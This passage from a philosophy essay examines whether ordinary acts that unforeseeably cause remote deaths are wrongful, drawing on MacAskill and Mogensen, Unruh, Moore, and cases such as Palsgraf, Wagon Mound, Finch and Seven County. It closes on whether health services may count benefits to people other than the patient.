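700,000 ÷ 28,000 = 25.

An act has to affect only about 28,000 days to alter one conception on average, and about 19,000 days to have an even chance of altering at least one. According to the same footnote, slightly affecting one person's whole lifetime alters one conception on average, which agrees with the 28,000-day figure.

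The error weakens their argument, because it makes drives that change nobody's identity look more common than they are. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, MacAskill and Mogensen give no figure and claim only that many everyday actions have major but unforeseeable long-term consequences, which the corrected sum supports.

Someone could accept the sum and still doubt that the consequences are major. Shiller argues in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that if the world contains many genuinely random events, an ordinary act hardly changes the chances of any broad kind of future, such as one with a genocide. He compares history to a long series of tosses using two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. We switch coins whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss agrees with the first coin's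 bias just under 51% of the time.

If Shiller is right, a consequentialist has little reason to worry about the distant effects of a drive. But the strict rule concerns particular victims, and the drive can lead to somebody's death even if the number of deaths stays about the same.

### Deaths the driver does not cause in the relevant way

A defender of the rule might say that these deaths are too remote to count as harms the driver does. MacAskill and Mogensen reject several versions of this reply. They use the example of the button with a tiny chance of killing a million people to argue against ignoring unlikely effects, and the example of the arms dealer to argue against the view that other people's choices break the connection. They also deny that a complicated causal chain makes the difference.

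Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends the rule but agrees that these replies fail. When a motorist runs over a pedestrian, the motorist's parents, the doctor who once cured her and the neighbour who delayed her with a chat all contributed to the death, but none of them did the harm. Unruh therefore applies the rule only to harms that are foreseeable or that follow directly from the act. This excuses the neighbour but not the man buying milk, because he can foresee that somebody will die as a result of his trip, though not who. She compares him to someone who tips a chemical into a well, knowing that it will eventually turn poisonous but not when or how.

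The comparison isn't quite fair, since the well would stay clean if he left the chemical alone, whereas with the milk people will die either way.

Unruh also considers a permission to take small risks. A ban on every act that might hurt someone would rule out using ovens and cars, and would leave people hardly any authority over their own bodies. But this permission doesn't cover the driver, who is nearly certain to cause a death eventually.

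Appealing to intention seems to be an easier solution, because people who go shopping don't intend to cause a fatal accident in the next century. Richard Chappell's blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits the philosopher David O'Brien with suggesting that the strict rule could cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Chappell doubts that this would satisfy most non-consequentialists. They also want to condemn Foot's rescuer, who neither intends to harm the woman on the path nor uses that harm as a means.

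Nye presses the objection with a case in which five people are dying of organ failure. You can save them either by taking the organs of one healthy person or by fetching a drug, which requires driving over four people trapped on the road. If the strict rule covers only intended harms, it favours killing the four over killing the one. Nye calls this justification for three extra deaths "preposterously narcissistic".

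A defender of double effect can answer that killing four to save five is disproportionate. But this answer brings back the original problem. Suppose an act must save at least two lives for every death it causes as a side effect, as in the invented rule for the strategic bomber. The drive's remote effects save only as many lives as they take, so this rule forbids the drive too. Double effect permits the drive only if saving one life is enough to justify causing one death as a side effect, and in that case it also permits Foot's rescuer to drive on.

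Chappell suspects that our intuitions about harming mostly follow how vivid the victim is, so that we care a great deal about someone we can see or touch and very little about an unknown person in the future. If so, he says, vividness is a poor reason for counting some harms more than others, and the rule against harming the person in front of us loses support as well. This is a guess about psychology, and other explanations fit the same intuitions. Our intuition about the woman on the path, for example, may instead reflect that the rescuer would raise her chance of dying from almost nothing to near certainty.

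### Whether sitting still is also doing

The argument also assumes that someone who sits still merely allows what follows, but Jonathan Bennett's account of doing and allowing suggests otherwise. Roughly, Bennett held that a person makes something happen if most of the other ways the person could have moved would not have led to it. Almost no other behaviour would have led to the exact future that follows from sitting still, so the person who sits still makes that future happen. That person would then have no reason to prefer staying at home to going out.

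MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history may depend on an act even if no single event in it does. Suppose that sitting still leads to three events, and that each alternative leads to two of the three, with every pair equally common. Each event would still have happened under two-thirds of the alternatives, so sitting still doesn't make any one of them happen, although the combination of all three depends on it.

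They also reject Bennett's account, using one of his own examples. Henry is lying in a sealed room, and if he stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. It seems wrong to say that Henry kills Bill by lying there. But if an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until he suffocates, you seem to have killed him. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they can't say what separates the two cases, so they aren't certain their argument implies that we should stay still. If it doesn't, they think it will imply something almost as unpleasant, such as that we should live without making any plans.

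Unruh grants them this assumption. She thinks that if every option counted as doing harm, people would have to choose the one that did least, and that would probably mean a very demanding duty towards the future. But this follows only if people can tell which option does least harm, and nobody can tell whether buying milk or staying at home does less.

### Victims who would not otherwise have existed

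Another reply relies on a common account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. A person who exists only because of the drive would not have been better off without it, so the drive can't harm them. If everyone born after some point exists only because of the drive, it can't harm anyone born after that point.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many non-consequentialists reject this account of harm. They add that the argument is mainly about people whose existence does not depend on the drive. If the drive causes a reckless motorist to be born, for example, the pedestrian he kills may be someone who would have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the drive.

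The lower end of that range looks more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new person alters 100 conceptions in a lifetime. After five generations, or about 150 years, the number of altered conceptions would be

100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10 billion,

which is more than the number of people now alive. The reply therefore limits the victims to roughly the next century and a half. That may help someone whose act does a great deal of good, but it doesn't help the man buying milk, since even one expected death outweighs his errand.

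### Acts that raise nobody's risk

The most promising reply is that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. It is as likely to save any given person, now or in the future, from an accident as to cause them one, and the driver benefits by getting his milk. It would then be hard for anyone to object to the drive beforehand.

MacAskill and Mogensen test this with Frances Kamm's example of a town that considers buying a computer-controlled ambulance. The brakes won't work if running over a pedestrian is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. Yet buying it seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that Foot's rescuer must stop. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the purchase would seem just as wrong if the law required every vehicle to drive itself,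 so the problem does not seem to be that the town is using the computer to do what a human driver may not.

Unruh thinks the reply passes this test. In one of Unruh's examples, a rock is lying on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall. Ann swaps it for an identical rock, which will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car. She may cause a death, but she hasn't increased any motorist's risk, as she would have by putting a rock on an empty rail. In a more ordinary example, a cyclist in the morning rush makes others swerve a little, which changes who rides over a piece of broken glass, but her being there doesn't make anyone more likely to get a puncture.

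Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, develops this into a limit on the doctrine. When an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the invented sum, the death the driver causes would then count as −1 instead of −10, and going out would total 0, the same as staying at home.

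Unruh argues that driving the ambulance would still be wrong, because an increased risk of one harm remains a reason against an act even when a reduced risk of another harm offsets it. She imagines a company whose product makes one cancer more likely and another less likely by the same amount. The company is still responsible for the first cancer. Similarly, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, even though it also makes them less likely to die from lack of treatment.

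This answer depends on how one sorts harms into kinds. Suppose a town installs a gate that stops runaway lorries by pushing one pedestrian under the wheels whenever this will save five others. If every death under a lorry is the same kind of harm, the gate reduces everyone's risk of it, and Unruh's rule provides no special objection to the gate. She can avoid this result by treating being pushed as a separate harm. Such fine distinctions don't count against the driver's trip, because no one knows of any kind of remote harm that it makes more likely, except being killed as a result of that trip. Unruh has to deny that this is a separate kind of harm, but someone who thinks each of us must avoid causing deaths ourselves will insist that it is.

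She supports this with a vaccination case. A health service knows that some vials in its store will cause the disease they are meant to prevent, but has no time to test them. Vaccinating everybody is still the best policy. An officer then finds a second store with the same proportion of bad vials and uses it instead because it involves less paperwork. The switch changes who will fall ill but not anyone's risk. Unruh thinks that the officer acts permissibly, and most people would probably agree. But the case is a little easier than the drive, because the officer works for a service that will make some people ill whichever store it uses.

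Unruh accepts that the people who fall ill may have a claim to compensation, but she thinks a claim after the event doesn't show that the officer should have acted differently. Someone who knows they will harm somebody may have to take reasonable precautions, but the man buying milk can't take any, since he can't find his victims and any attempt to compensate them would have remote effects of its own.

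A drawback of her view is that the doctrine of doing and allowing no longer explains why the arms dealer should refuse a sale that a competitor would certainly make instead, since he increases nobody's risk. The explanation would have to be that he joins in the regime's wrongdoing, as Gardner's account of being implicated suggests. Nye also challenges rules that protect only identifiable victims, using an example in which pressing a button sends robots to kill four people picked from a list of everyone in the world. Unruh's rule forbids pressing the button, because doing so slightly increases everyone's risk.

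### A life spent on posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. Most non-consequentialists allow people to do harm for a sufficiently larger benefit. Buying milk doesn't provide one, but reducing the risk of human extinction might. They cite a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting that risk by one in a hundred million is worth at least 100 million lives. In the invented sum, an act that leads to a million deaths and a million rescues comes to −9 million, so a benefit of that size would easily justify it.

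Southan points out in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that this solution requires both that large enough benefits can justify doing harm and that only tireless work for the distant future reliably produces benefits that large. A person who accepts both claims may act, but, as MacAskill and Mogensen put it, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Non-consequentialists could then no longer complain that consequentialism asks too much. This doesn't trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never found the complaint convincing.

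The solution may not work even for people willing to live this way. Kollin and colleagues doubt that we can tell which acts make extinction more likely, and if they are right, working for the distant future is as much of a gamble as buying milk. A longer future will also contain more killings, and whoever prolonged it will have helped to bring them about. If each killing counts ten times as much as each rescue, as in the invented calculation, the extra centuries must contain far more good than harm for prolonging the future to be permissible.

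Ignoring all remote effects would also be hard to accept, since it would excuse the engineers who know that their waste store will leak in 200 years. The reply based on risk doesn't require this, because the leak makes people who live nearby more likely to fall ill. The engineers must therefore count it, but the driver may still go to the shop. A non-consequentialist who follows Unruh gives up the claim that doing harm is always worse than allowing it, while one who follows MacAskill and Mogensen keeps the claim and has to condemn almost everything that ordinary people do. Giving up the claim is much easier to accept, unless there is independent reason to think that causing a death is seriously wrong even when it leaves everyone's chances as they were.

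A better test than the Dice of Fortuna would keep the number of deaths fixed. Suppose a machine has secretly picked one of a town's 1,000 residents and will kill that person at midnight. Nobody can stop it, but anyone who presses a button gets a dollar and makes the machine pick again. Pressing leaves each resident's risk at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that somebody will die who would otherwise have lived. If pressing is as wrong as an ordinary killing, Unruh's limit on the doctrine is mistaken and the argument for doing nothing still stands. If it is merely callous, the strict rule protects people from being put at greater risk, and the driver doesn't break it.

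## Whether an effect counts for less at the end of a long causal chain

The man buying milk might offer a simpler defence, which is that deaths so many steps away from his errand should weigh very little against it. He could mean that a remote effect is less likely to happen, because any step on the way to it may fail, or that it matters less even when it is certain. People often confuse the two claims because most long chains are also uncertain.

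### How probability falls along a chain

Suppose an effect will happen only if ten things happen in turn. If each of them has a 90% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of the effect is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If each has only a 50% chance, it is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

As with Bentham's unpaid tax, an expected-value calculation gives less weight to an effect at the end of a long causal chain without any special rule about distance. The weight depends on how probable each link is as well as on how many links there are. Ten links at 99.9% each leave a 99% chance of the effect, while a single link at 50% leaves a 50% chance.

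Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if they aren't adjusted for the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a road, a station and a housing estate each have a 50% chance of going ahead, but all three depend on the same loan and nothing else is in doubt. Multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that all three go ahead. The real chance is 50%, because once the road goes ahead the other two are certain.

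The chance of one route to an effect is also different from the chance of the effect. If 1,000 independent routes lead to the same harm and each has a 0.001 chance, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This is why MacAskill and Mogensen can be confident that a drive to the shop will lead to somebody's death, even though any particular story about how it happens is very unlikely.

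### The Mystery Box

To find out whether the length of a causal chain matters in itself, we need a long chain with a certain outcome. MacAskill and Mogensen describe one in which an illusionist called Fantastico invites you on stage, where an enormous opaque box has a button on top. The box contains a machine with millions of separate mechanisms, and nobody knows how it works. But Fantastico knows that if you press the button, the machine will run its course and the person in the middle of the front row will die. MacAskill and Mogensen think that if you press it, you have clearly killed her.

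They designed the case to answer an objection based on Woollard's theory of doing and allowing. Woollard holds that a person does harm only if every fact in the chain from his behaviour to the harm is of the right kind, which usually means that it is about something happening and not about something failing to happen. The chain from a drive to a death a century later has so many links that one of them is probably of the wrong kind, and then the driver would merely have allowed the death. Suppose, with invented figures, that each link has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong kind and that there are 10,000 links. The chance that they are all of the right kind is

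0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

But the same reasoning would show that you almost certainly don't kill the woman in the front row. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that either the multiplication or the requirement on each link must be mistaken, and they leave open which.

The box also causes trouble for anyone who thinks that an effect loses weight at each step. Suppose each link takes away only one part in 100,000 of the weight that remains. After a million links, the woman's death would count as

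0.99999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

of a death. Shooting one person would then be about as bad as killing 22,000 people with a box like Fantastico's. Someone could reply that the weight falls to a half and stays there, but McMahan's objection to a fixed discount on provoked deaths applies here too, because the rule would sometimes favour the option that kills more people.

None of this makes the driver a killer. Pressing the button raises one woman's risk of dying from almost nothing to certainty, while the driver's trip raises nobody's risk. If he is innocent, this difference in risk explains why better than the number of steps in the causal chain does.

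### Causes that fade

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, thinks that causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for you to be reading this sentence, but Moore thinks so many other events contributed that Caesar's responsibility for it ended long ago. Distance in space and time is at most a rough sign of this weakening. The causal chain can be short even when a poisoner posts sweets across a continent or a buried bomb goes off many years later.

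*Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee 2013) separates two ideas in Moore's account. The first is that causes can differ in influence even when they are equally close to the effect, as when two attackers wound a man who bleeds to death and one wound bleeds more. The second is that a cause weakens in proportion to the number of events between it and the effect. Moore uses the second idea to replace the rule that a later person's free choice breaks the causal chain. He thinks no event has that power, and that earlier people are less responsible simply because more events lie between them and the harm.

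Moore's main example is a streetcar whose driver speeds recklessly early in the journey. Because of the speeding, the car is passing a tree just as it falls, and the tree injures a passenger. He thinks the speeding doesn't count as a legal cause of the injury because too many events came in between.

The streetcar example can be explained without appealing to the length of the causal chain. A streetcar running on time was just as likely to meet a falling tree, so the speeding didn't make this kind of injury more likely. If the driver had speeded only for the last few yards, the chain would be very short, but we would still not blame him for the injury. If his speeding had instead damaged a brake that failed an hour later, we would blame him for the crash. A Massachusetts court reasoned similarly in 1859 about a railway that carelessly delayed a load of wool, which a flood then ruined in the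 depot. It held that the delay was not the proximate cause of the loss, meaning a cause close enough to make the railway liable.

Beebee's main objection is that nobody can measure the fading. Within one chain, we can say that the man who fired the gun was closer to the death than the man who loaded it. But a court would also have to compare the streetcar case with that of a shipyard worker who breathes in asbestos and develops cancer years later, and to do that it would need to count the events in each. Events have parts. A wedding includes the vows and the hymns, the hymns have verses, and the verses have words. Unless there is some principled place to stop dividing, any two events will have infinitely many others between them.

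She adds that the law sometimes recognises very long chains. In the late 1980s the United States paid reparations for interning Japanese Americans in the Second World War, and a tribunal in New Zealand hears Maori claims about treaty breaches going back to 1840. No measure could count an hour as too long in the streetcar case and 170 years as short enough in the land claims. The land example doesn't fully support this argument, because someone who still holds stolen land may be doing a wrong today. The asbestos case is harder for Moore, since the employer's wrong ended when the worker left the shipyard.

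Moore partly answers the Mystery Box in a note to his 2012 reply to Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, where he says that other factors can compete with a person's act only if they are not effects of it. Every mechanism in the box moves because you pressed the button, so nothing competes with your act and the death counts in full. On this version, an effect at the end of a chain counts for less only when outside causes join the chain. But suppose the machine also needs a hundred people in the street to switch on their lights, as they do every evening. Pressing the button is now one of a hundred and one contributions, though the woman is in just as much danger, and someone who knows all this has no better excuse for pressing it than before.

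Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, argues that treating causation as a matter of degree has counterintuitive results. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, thinks Moore leans too heavily on his own intuitions. Even if Moore is right, his view is about how much responsibility a person bears for past harm. A person might deserve less blame for a remote death even if causing it was no more permissible than causing a death directly.

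### A line with no sharp edge

Moore accepts that the line between near and remote causes is vague, like the line between middle age and old age, but this doesn't show that there is no line. Nobody becomes old on a particular birthday, yet a man of ninety is old and a man of twenty isn't. If the number of links could never matter because one more link never does, then by the same reasoning nobody would ever be old, because one more day never makes anyone old.

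The same comparison shows that a vague boundary needs a relevant factor that changes gradually. Many countries let people vote at eighteen. That age is partly arbitrary, since nobody's judgement suddenly changes that day, but judgement does grow between the ages of eight and twenty-eight, and it matters to voting. Along most causal chains, the probability of the effect falls gradually, and that matters to what we should do, so "too remote" can mark a real boundary in the way that "too unlikely" does. In the Mystery Box, the probability stays the same from one end of the chain to the other, and nothing else seems to change that could justify a boundary.

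Someone deciding what to do doesn't need a cut-off. If a chain of ten links, each 90% likely to hold, grows by one more, the chance of the effect falls from 0.35 to 0.31, and the person can give the effect slightly less weight. A court can't do this so easily, because it has to decide whether the defendant is liable.

### Mrs Palsgraf and the fireworks

Some courts have set fixed limits on how far responsibility extends. Under an old rule of English law, a killer was guilty of murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Under New York's "first house" rule, someone who carelessly started a fire had to pay the owner of the first building it spread to, but not the owners of the buildings beyond. Rules like these are easy to apply, but under the New York rule two owners could suffer the same loss and only the first would be compensated.

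The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two guards, helping a man onto a moving train, knocked a parcel out of his arms. The parcel was wrapped in newspaper and contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell and injured her. A jury awarded her damages, but New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guards might have been careless with the parcel, but that the railway had not wronged Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing so far away.

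Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone has a duty to the whole world not to create unreasonable risks, so a careless person wrongs whoever gets hurt. But he said that courts stop tracing events at a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic.

Andrews imagined a driver who carelessly hits a car full of dynamite. The explosion kills a man on the pavement nearby, and flying glass cuts one person at a window opposite and another a block away. Ten blocks away, a nursemaid jumps at the noise and drops a baby. Andrews expected everyone to agree that the driver need not pay for the baby's injury, but he offered no formula for reaching this result. He listed factors for a court to consider, such as whether one event led naturally to the next, how foreseeable the result was, and how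 far away it was in space and time. He would have let Mrs Palsgraf keep her award, because the explosion followed the guards' act at once and she was not far off.

Knobe and Shapiro report that William Prosser and Page Keeton, two of the legal realists who saw rulings on proximate cause as disguised moral judgements, thought "responsible cause" would be a better name for the concept. According to Open Casebook, the newest American restatement of tort law uses the term "scope of liability" instead.

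Cardozo and Andrews disagreed about who should bear a loss that had already happened. If we ask what the guards should have done, the length of the chain matters much less. They could see a man about to fall, carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper. The chance that helping him would injure a woman at the far end of the platform was tiny, so even someone who doesn't discount remote harms would have given it almost no weight.

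### Oil in Sydney Harbour

English courts once used a test of directness. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workmen carelessly dropped a plank into a ship's hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned out. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the shipowners won compensation for the whole ship because the fire was the direct result of the carelessness.

The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, rejected this test in 1961. The crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, hot metal ignited floating cotton waste, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, and the Privy Council held that the ship's operators were not liable. Lord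 Simonds thought it unjust to make someone pay for every consequence of a slight fault, however grave and unforeseeable, merely because it was "direct".

The owners of two ships that burned in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966. The oil, the fire and the number of steps between them were the same in both cases, but the evidence was different. In the first case, the wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that the danger was foreseeable, since their own men had been welding above the oil. The shipowners' evidence showed that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have seen a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held that a reasonable man doesn't ignore even a small risk of serious damage if he can easily prevent it.

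Foreseeability doesn't settle every case. If a man punches someone with an unusually thin skull and the victim dies, the man has legally caused the death, however rare the condition. The law does seem to give extra weight here to a harm that follows closely from the act. But the punch was wrong anyway, and the rule decides only who is responsible for its unlucky result. A doctor who gives a careful injection to a patient with an undetectable allergy may cause death just as directly, but she has done nothing wrong.

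### Wells in Surrey

In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the emissions from burning oil are effects of drilling for it. A company wanted to take oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey over 20 years. The law required an environmental impact assessment of the project's "direct and indirect" significant effects, including those on the climate. The council accepted an assessment that counted only the greenhouse gases released at the site, and Sarah Finch, who lived locally, challenged the decision.

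The judges ruled for her by three to two. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on both sides' agreement that if the company extracted the oil, people would inevitably refine and burn it. Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025) explains that Leggatt considered three tests of causation: whether the emissions would have happened without the project, whether the project was both necessary and sufficient for them, and whether anything unusual came in between. The project passed all three, so he didn't have to choose between them. Refining made no difference because it doesn't change the oil's nature or purpose. The place where people burned the oil didn't matter either, since the gases warm the climate wherever they come from.

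The High Court had worried that a steelworks would then have to account for the emissions of every car and aircraft made with its steel. Leggatt answered that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor could reasonably decide that any estimate would be guesswork. Oil also passes through factories and customers, but its end use is predictable, so the difference is again one of probability.

Leggatt was certain about what happens to oil once it is out of the ground, which is a different question from how much more oil the world burns because of the well. He cited a United Nations report estimating that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by only 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term, because other producers supply the rest. If the wells held, hypothetically, a million barrels, all of it would burn, but drilling would add only 200,000 to 600,000 barrels to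 world consumption. Somebody judging the project by its consequences should count only those added barrels. Leggatt mentioned the estimate to show that drilling still adds to emissions, but the assessment he required covers everything the oil will emit.

Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that emissions from burning the oil were not, on a natural reading, effects "of the project". He also argued that national governments set policy on such emissions, and that a local planning authority should not make decisions based on its own views about them.

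### A railway in Utah

Eleven months later, the US Supreme Court decided a similar question the other way. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. A lower court had found the environmental review inadequate because it did not fully consider the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices ruled 8 to 0 that the board responsible for approving railways did not have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place.

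Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave two main reasons. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a review of the "proposed action", which he took to be the railway and not other projects that might follow it. He also held that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", even where its effects are foreseeable. He accepted that a distant effect could still count, such as pollution that runs off the site and harms fish many miles downstream.

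| | *Finch* | *Seven County* |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Oil wells | Railway for carrying oil |
| Disputed effects | Emissions from burning the oil | Effects of drilling and refining by other firms |
| Later steps | Transport, refining, sale, burning | Decisions to drill, transport, refining |
| Words of the law | "direct and indirect" effects | "proposed action" |
| Do the effects belong in the review? | Yes | Not necessarily |

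In the Surrey case, the judges in London asked how sure they could be that the emissions would follow, while in the Utah case the judges in Washington asked whether the new wells belonged to a different project. The number of links in the chain doesn't explain the difference between the rulings, because the Surrey emissions come after transport, refining and sale, while the Utah wells would be one business decision away from the railway. The involvement of other people doesn't explain it either, since the Surrey emissions also depend on drivers freely choosing to burn petrol.

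Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts that the review should start from the proposed action, but criticises Kavanaugh's inference from this that the causal chain is broken. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* calls proximate cause a notoriously slippery concept that gives courts little guidance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result as Kavanaugh on narrower grounds. Relying on earlier cases, she reasoned that an agency need not study harms it has no legal power to act on, and that the railway board could not refuse a line because of what other firms would do with the oil.

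### Two statutes and an ethical question

Both courts were interpreting laws about what officials must find out before they choose, not deciding whether anyone may drill. The European directive behind the British rules covers "indirect, secondary, cumulative" and long-term effects, as 4-5 Gray's Inn Square's *Climate change must be counted* sets out, while the American Act has no such list. The courts also took different views of their own role. The American justices told judges to defer to an agency's choices about the scope of a review, whereas the British judges unanimously held that whether emissions from burning oil are effects of a well can't depend on which council is asked. The Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch* reports that Leggatt accepted that what counts as a cause depends on why one is asking, which makes it risky to apply either court's answer to ethics.

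Some of the judges' reasons also apply to private decisions. If Leggatt is right that the oil will certainly burn, a landowner deciding whether to lease a field to drillers has the same reason as a planning officer to take the emissions into account. Lord Sales and Justice Sotomayor based their arguments on which official should deal with an effect, and both assumed that some other public body could do so. A landowner can rely on that argument only if somebody else is dealing with the emissions.

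Counting an effect also doesn't mean it will decide the matter. British ministers approved two North Sea fields, Jackdaw in June 2022 and Rosebank in September 2023. Greenpeace challenged both decisions (Hamid, 2026, *Jackdaw and Rosebank*). After *Finch*, Scotland's Court of Session set aside both approvals because they had left out the emissions from burning the oil and gas. *Waiting or Pushing?* (Hilson, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Energy Secretary agreed to a new consent for Jackdaw, in a decision that dealt with those emissions. On 3 December the government had still not decided about Rosebank, according to *Burnham Says Rosebank Decision Will Come Soon Amid Delay Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026).

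## Whether health services may ignore benefits to people other than the patient

Many health services count only a treatment's effects on the patient when they assess it. Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug that Alan and Beth both need. Either would gain ten quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of 1. Alan lives alone. Beth supports three children, and if she died, each of them would lose the equivalent of one year in full health. These figures are invented.

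If only the benefit to the patient counts, the hospital has no reason to prefer either patient and might toss a coin. If benefits to the children count too, Beth ranks first, by 13 QALYs to 10. Counting these benefits can also reverse a ranking. If Alan stood to gain 12 QALYs, he would rank first on the patients' benefits alone, but Beth would still rank first on the total.

Now suppose Beth has no children but is a nurse, whose work will give her patients 40 QALYs over the rest of her career. The hospital can't credit her with all 40, because another nurse would do most of that work if she died. If a replacement would achieve 90% of it, saving Beth adds 4 QALYs for her patients.

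| Patient | Own gain | Gain to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Beth, with three children | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Beth, as a nurse | 10 | 4 | 14 |

"Direct" in this debate usually means falling on the person treated.

### Spheres and claims

In *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, Dan Brock (2003) distinguishes the question of whose benefits count from the question of whether only health benefits count. Treating a surgeon who would go on to save five other patients brings an indirect health benefit. If a medicine cured a man and also made him wise, the wisdom would be a direct benefit unrelated to health. Most of the disputed benefits are both indirect and unrelated to health, such as an employer's gain when a worker recovers.

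Brock starts with a presumption in favour of counting all benefits, because a benefit to someone other than the patient is just as real. One reason for leaving some out is the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate spheres, which holds that each kind of good should be distributed by its own rule. On this view, punishment should go to the guilty, votes to citizens, and medical care to those who need it.

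Brock doubts that the purpose of health care can settle this question, because its purpose depends on what the people who provide and use it want from it. Germany created the first universal health care system in the nineteenth century partly to strengthen the state with a healthier workforce. Patients sometimes turn down the treatment that is best for their health because it would spoil other parts of their lives. So anyone who wants health services to consider only health must give a moral argument for it.

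Brock argues that fairness gives health services a reason to ignore benefits to people other than the patient. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's notion of a claim, which is a duty owed to the person herself. Suppose two groups of patients have the same illness, but one group is employed and the other is retired. Treating the workers would also help their employers, but the hospital doesn't owe the workers treatment for their employers' sake. The two groups therefore have equal claims, and fairness requires giving them equal chances of treatment. A large enough benefit to others could outweigh fairness, but choosing the workers would still be unfair to the retired patients.

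Frances Kamm gives a different reason in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), based on Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. She thinks the hospital treats the retired patients this way, because it rejects each of them "on the grounds that he is not a means". We normally break the principle by exploiting someone, but nobody is exploiting the workers, since they get the treatment they want.

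### A runner, a doctor and a machine

Kamm doesn't object to every benefit that reaches a third person. In one case Brock discusses, A, B and C all need a drug, and we can get it to either A or B. B is a fast runner who could take some of it to C. Kamm thinks it fair to choose B, because C needs the drug as much as the others do. But if B were a doctor who would operate on C, she thinks choosing B would be unfair to A, because C needs the doctor rather than the drug. James Griffin, a commentator on Brock's paper, asked why we should consider only the drug, since doctors are medical resources too and saving one also serves the purpose of saving lives.

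Richard Chappell's blog post *Direct vs. Indirect Beneficiaries* (2012) denies that giving the drug to the doctor rather than the other patient treats anyone merely as a means. The two matter equally as ends, and the doctor gets the drug because a dozen other people, who are also ends, will die without him. In a comment on the post, Toby Ord imagines that the hospital instead uses a machine that will save the dozen if someone puts the drug into it. Using the drug this way looks like an ordinary case of saving the larger number, and saving the doctor does the same good and saves one more life. Ord thinks that if you sent the drug for the machine and then learned that the hospital relies on a doctor who needs the drug himself, it would be very odd to cancel the order.

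Kamm could reply that a machine isn't a patient, so putting the drug into it doesn't involve ranking patients by their usefulness. But then the dozen lose their priority only because their rescuer is also ill, which would be hard to justify to them.

Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, uses the example of a pharmacist instead. A dose of medicine can save either two children or the pharmacist, who would then make more in time to save three other children. Chappell would save the pharmacist, which would save four people instead of two. This is a weaker example against Kamm, who might allow saving the pharmacist because the three children need the same medicine, as C does in the case of the runner.

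### Four arguments for exclusion

The fullest reply is du Toit and Millum's *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (2016), which begins by asking what makes a benefit indirect. Brock ties directness to the purpose of the activity, and Kamm sometimes ties it to what a resource is designed for. Du Toit and Millum object that both accounts depend on how we describe the purpose. If we give the surgeon the drug to cure her disease, saving her patients' lives is an indirect benefit, but it becomes a direct one if we describe our purpose as saving lives.

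They also consider a theory from the philosophy of science, according to which a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it exists. On this theory, a kidney's function is clearly to remove waste from the blood, because that is why it exists. But a cancer drug may exist because it shrinks tumours, because it prolongs lives or because its makers expected a profit, and the history of a company's decisions is a poor basis for a moral distinction. They conclude that only the difference between the people who receive the resource and everyone else could matter morally. They then examine four arguments for ignoring benefits to everyone else.

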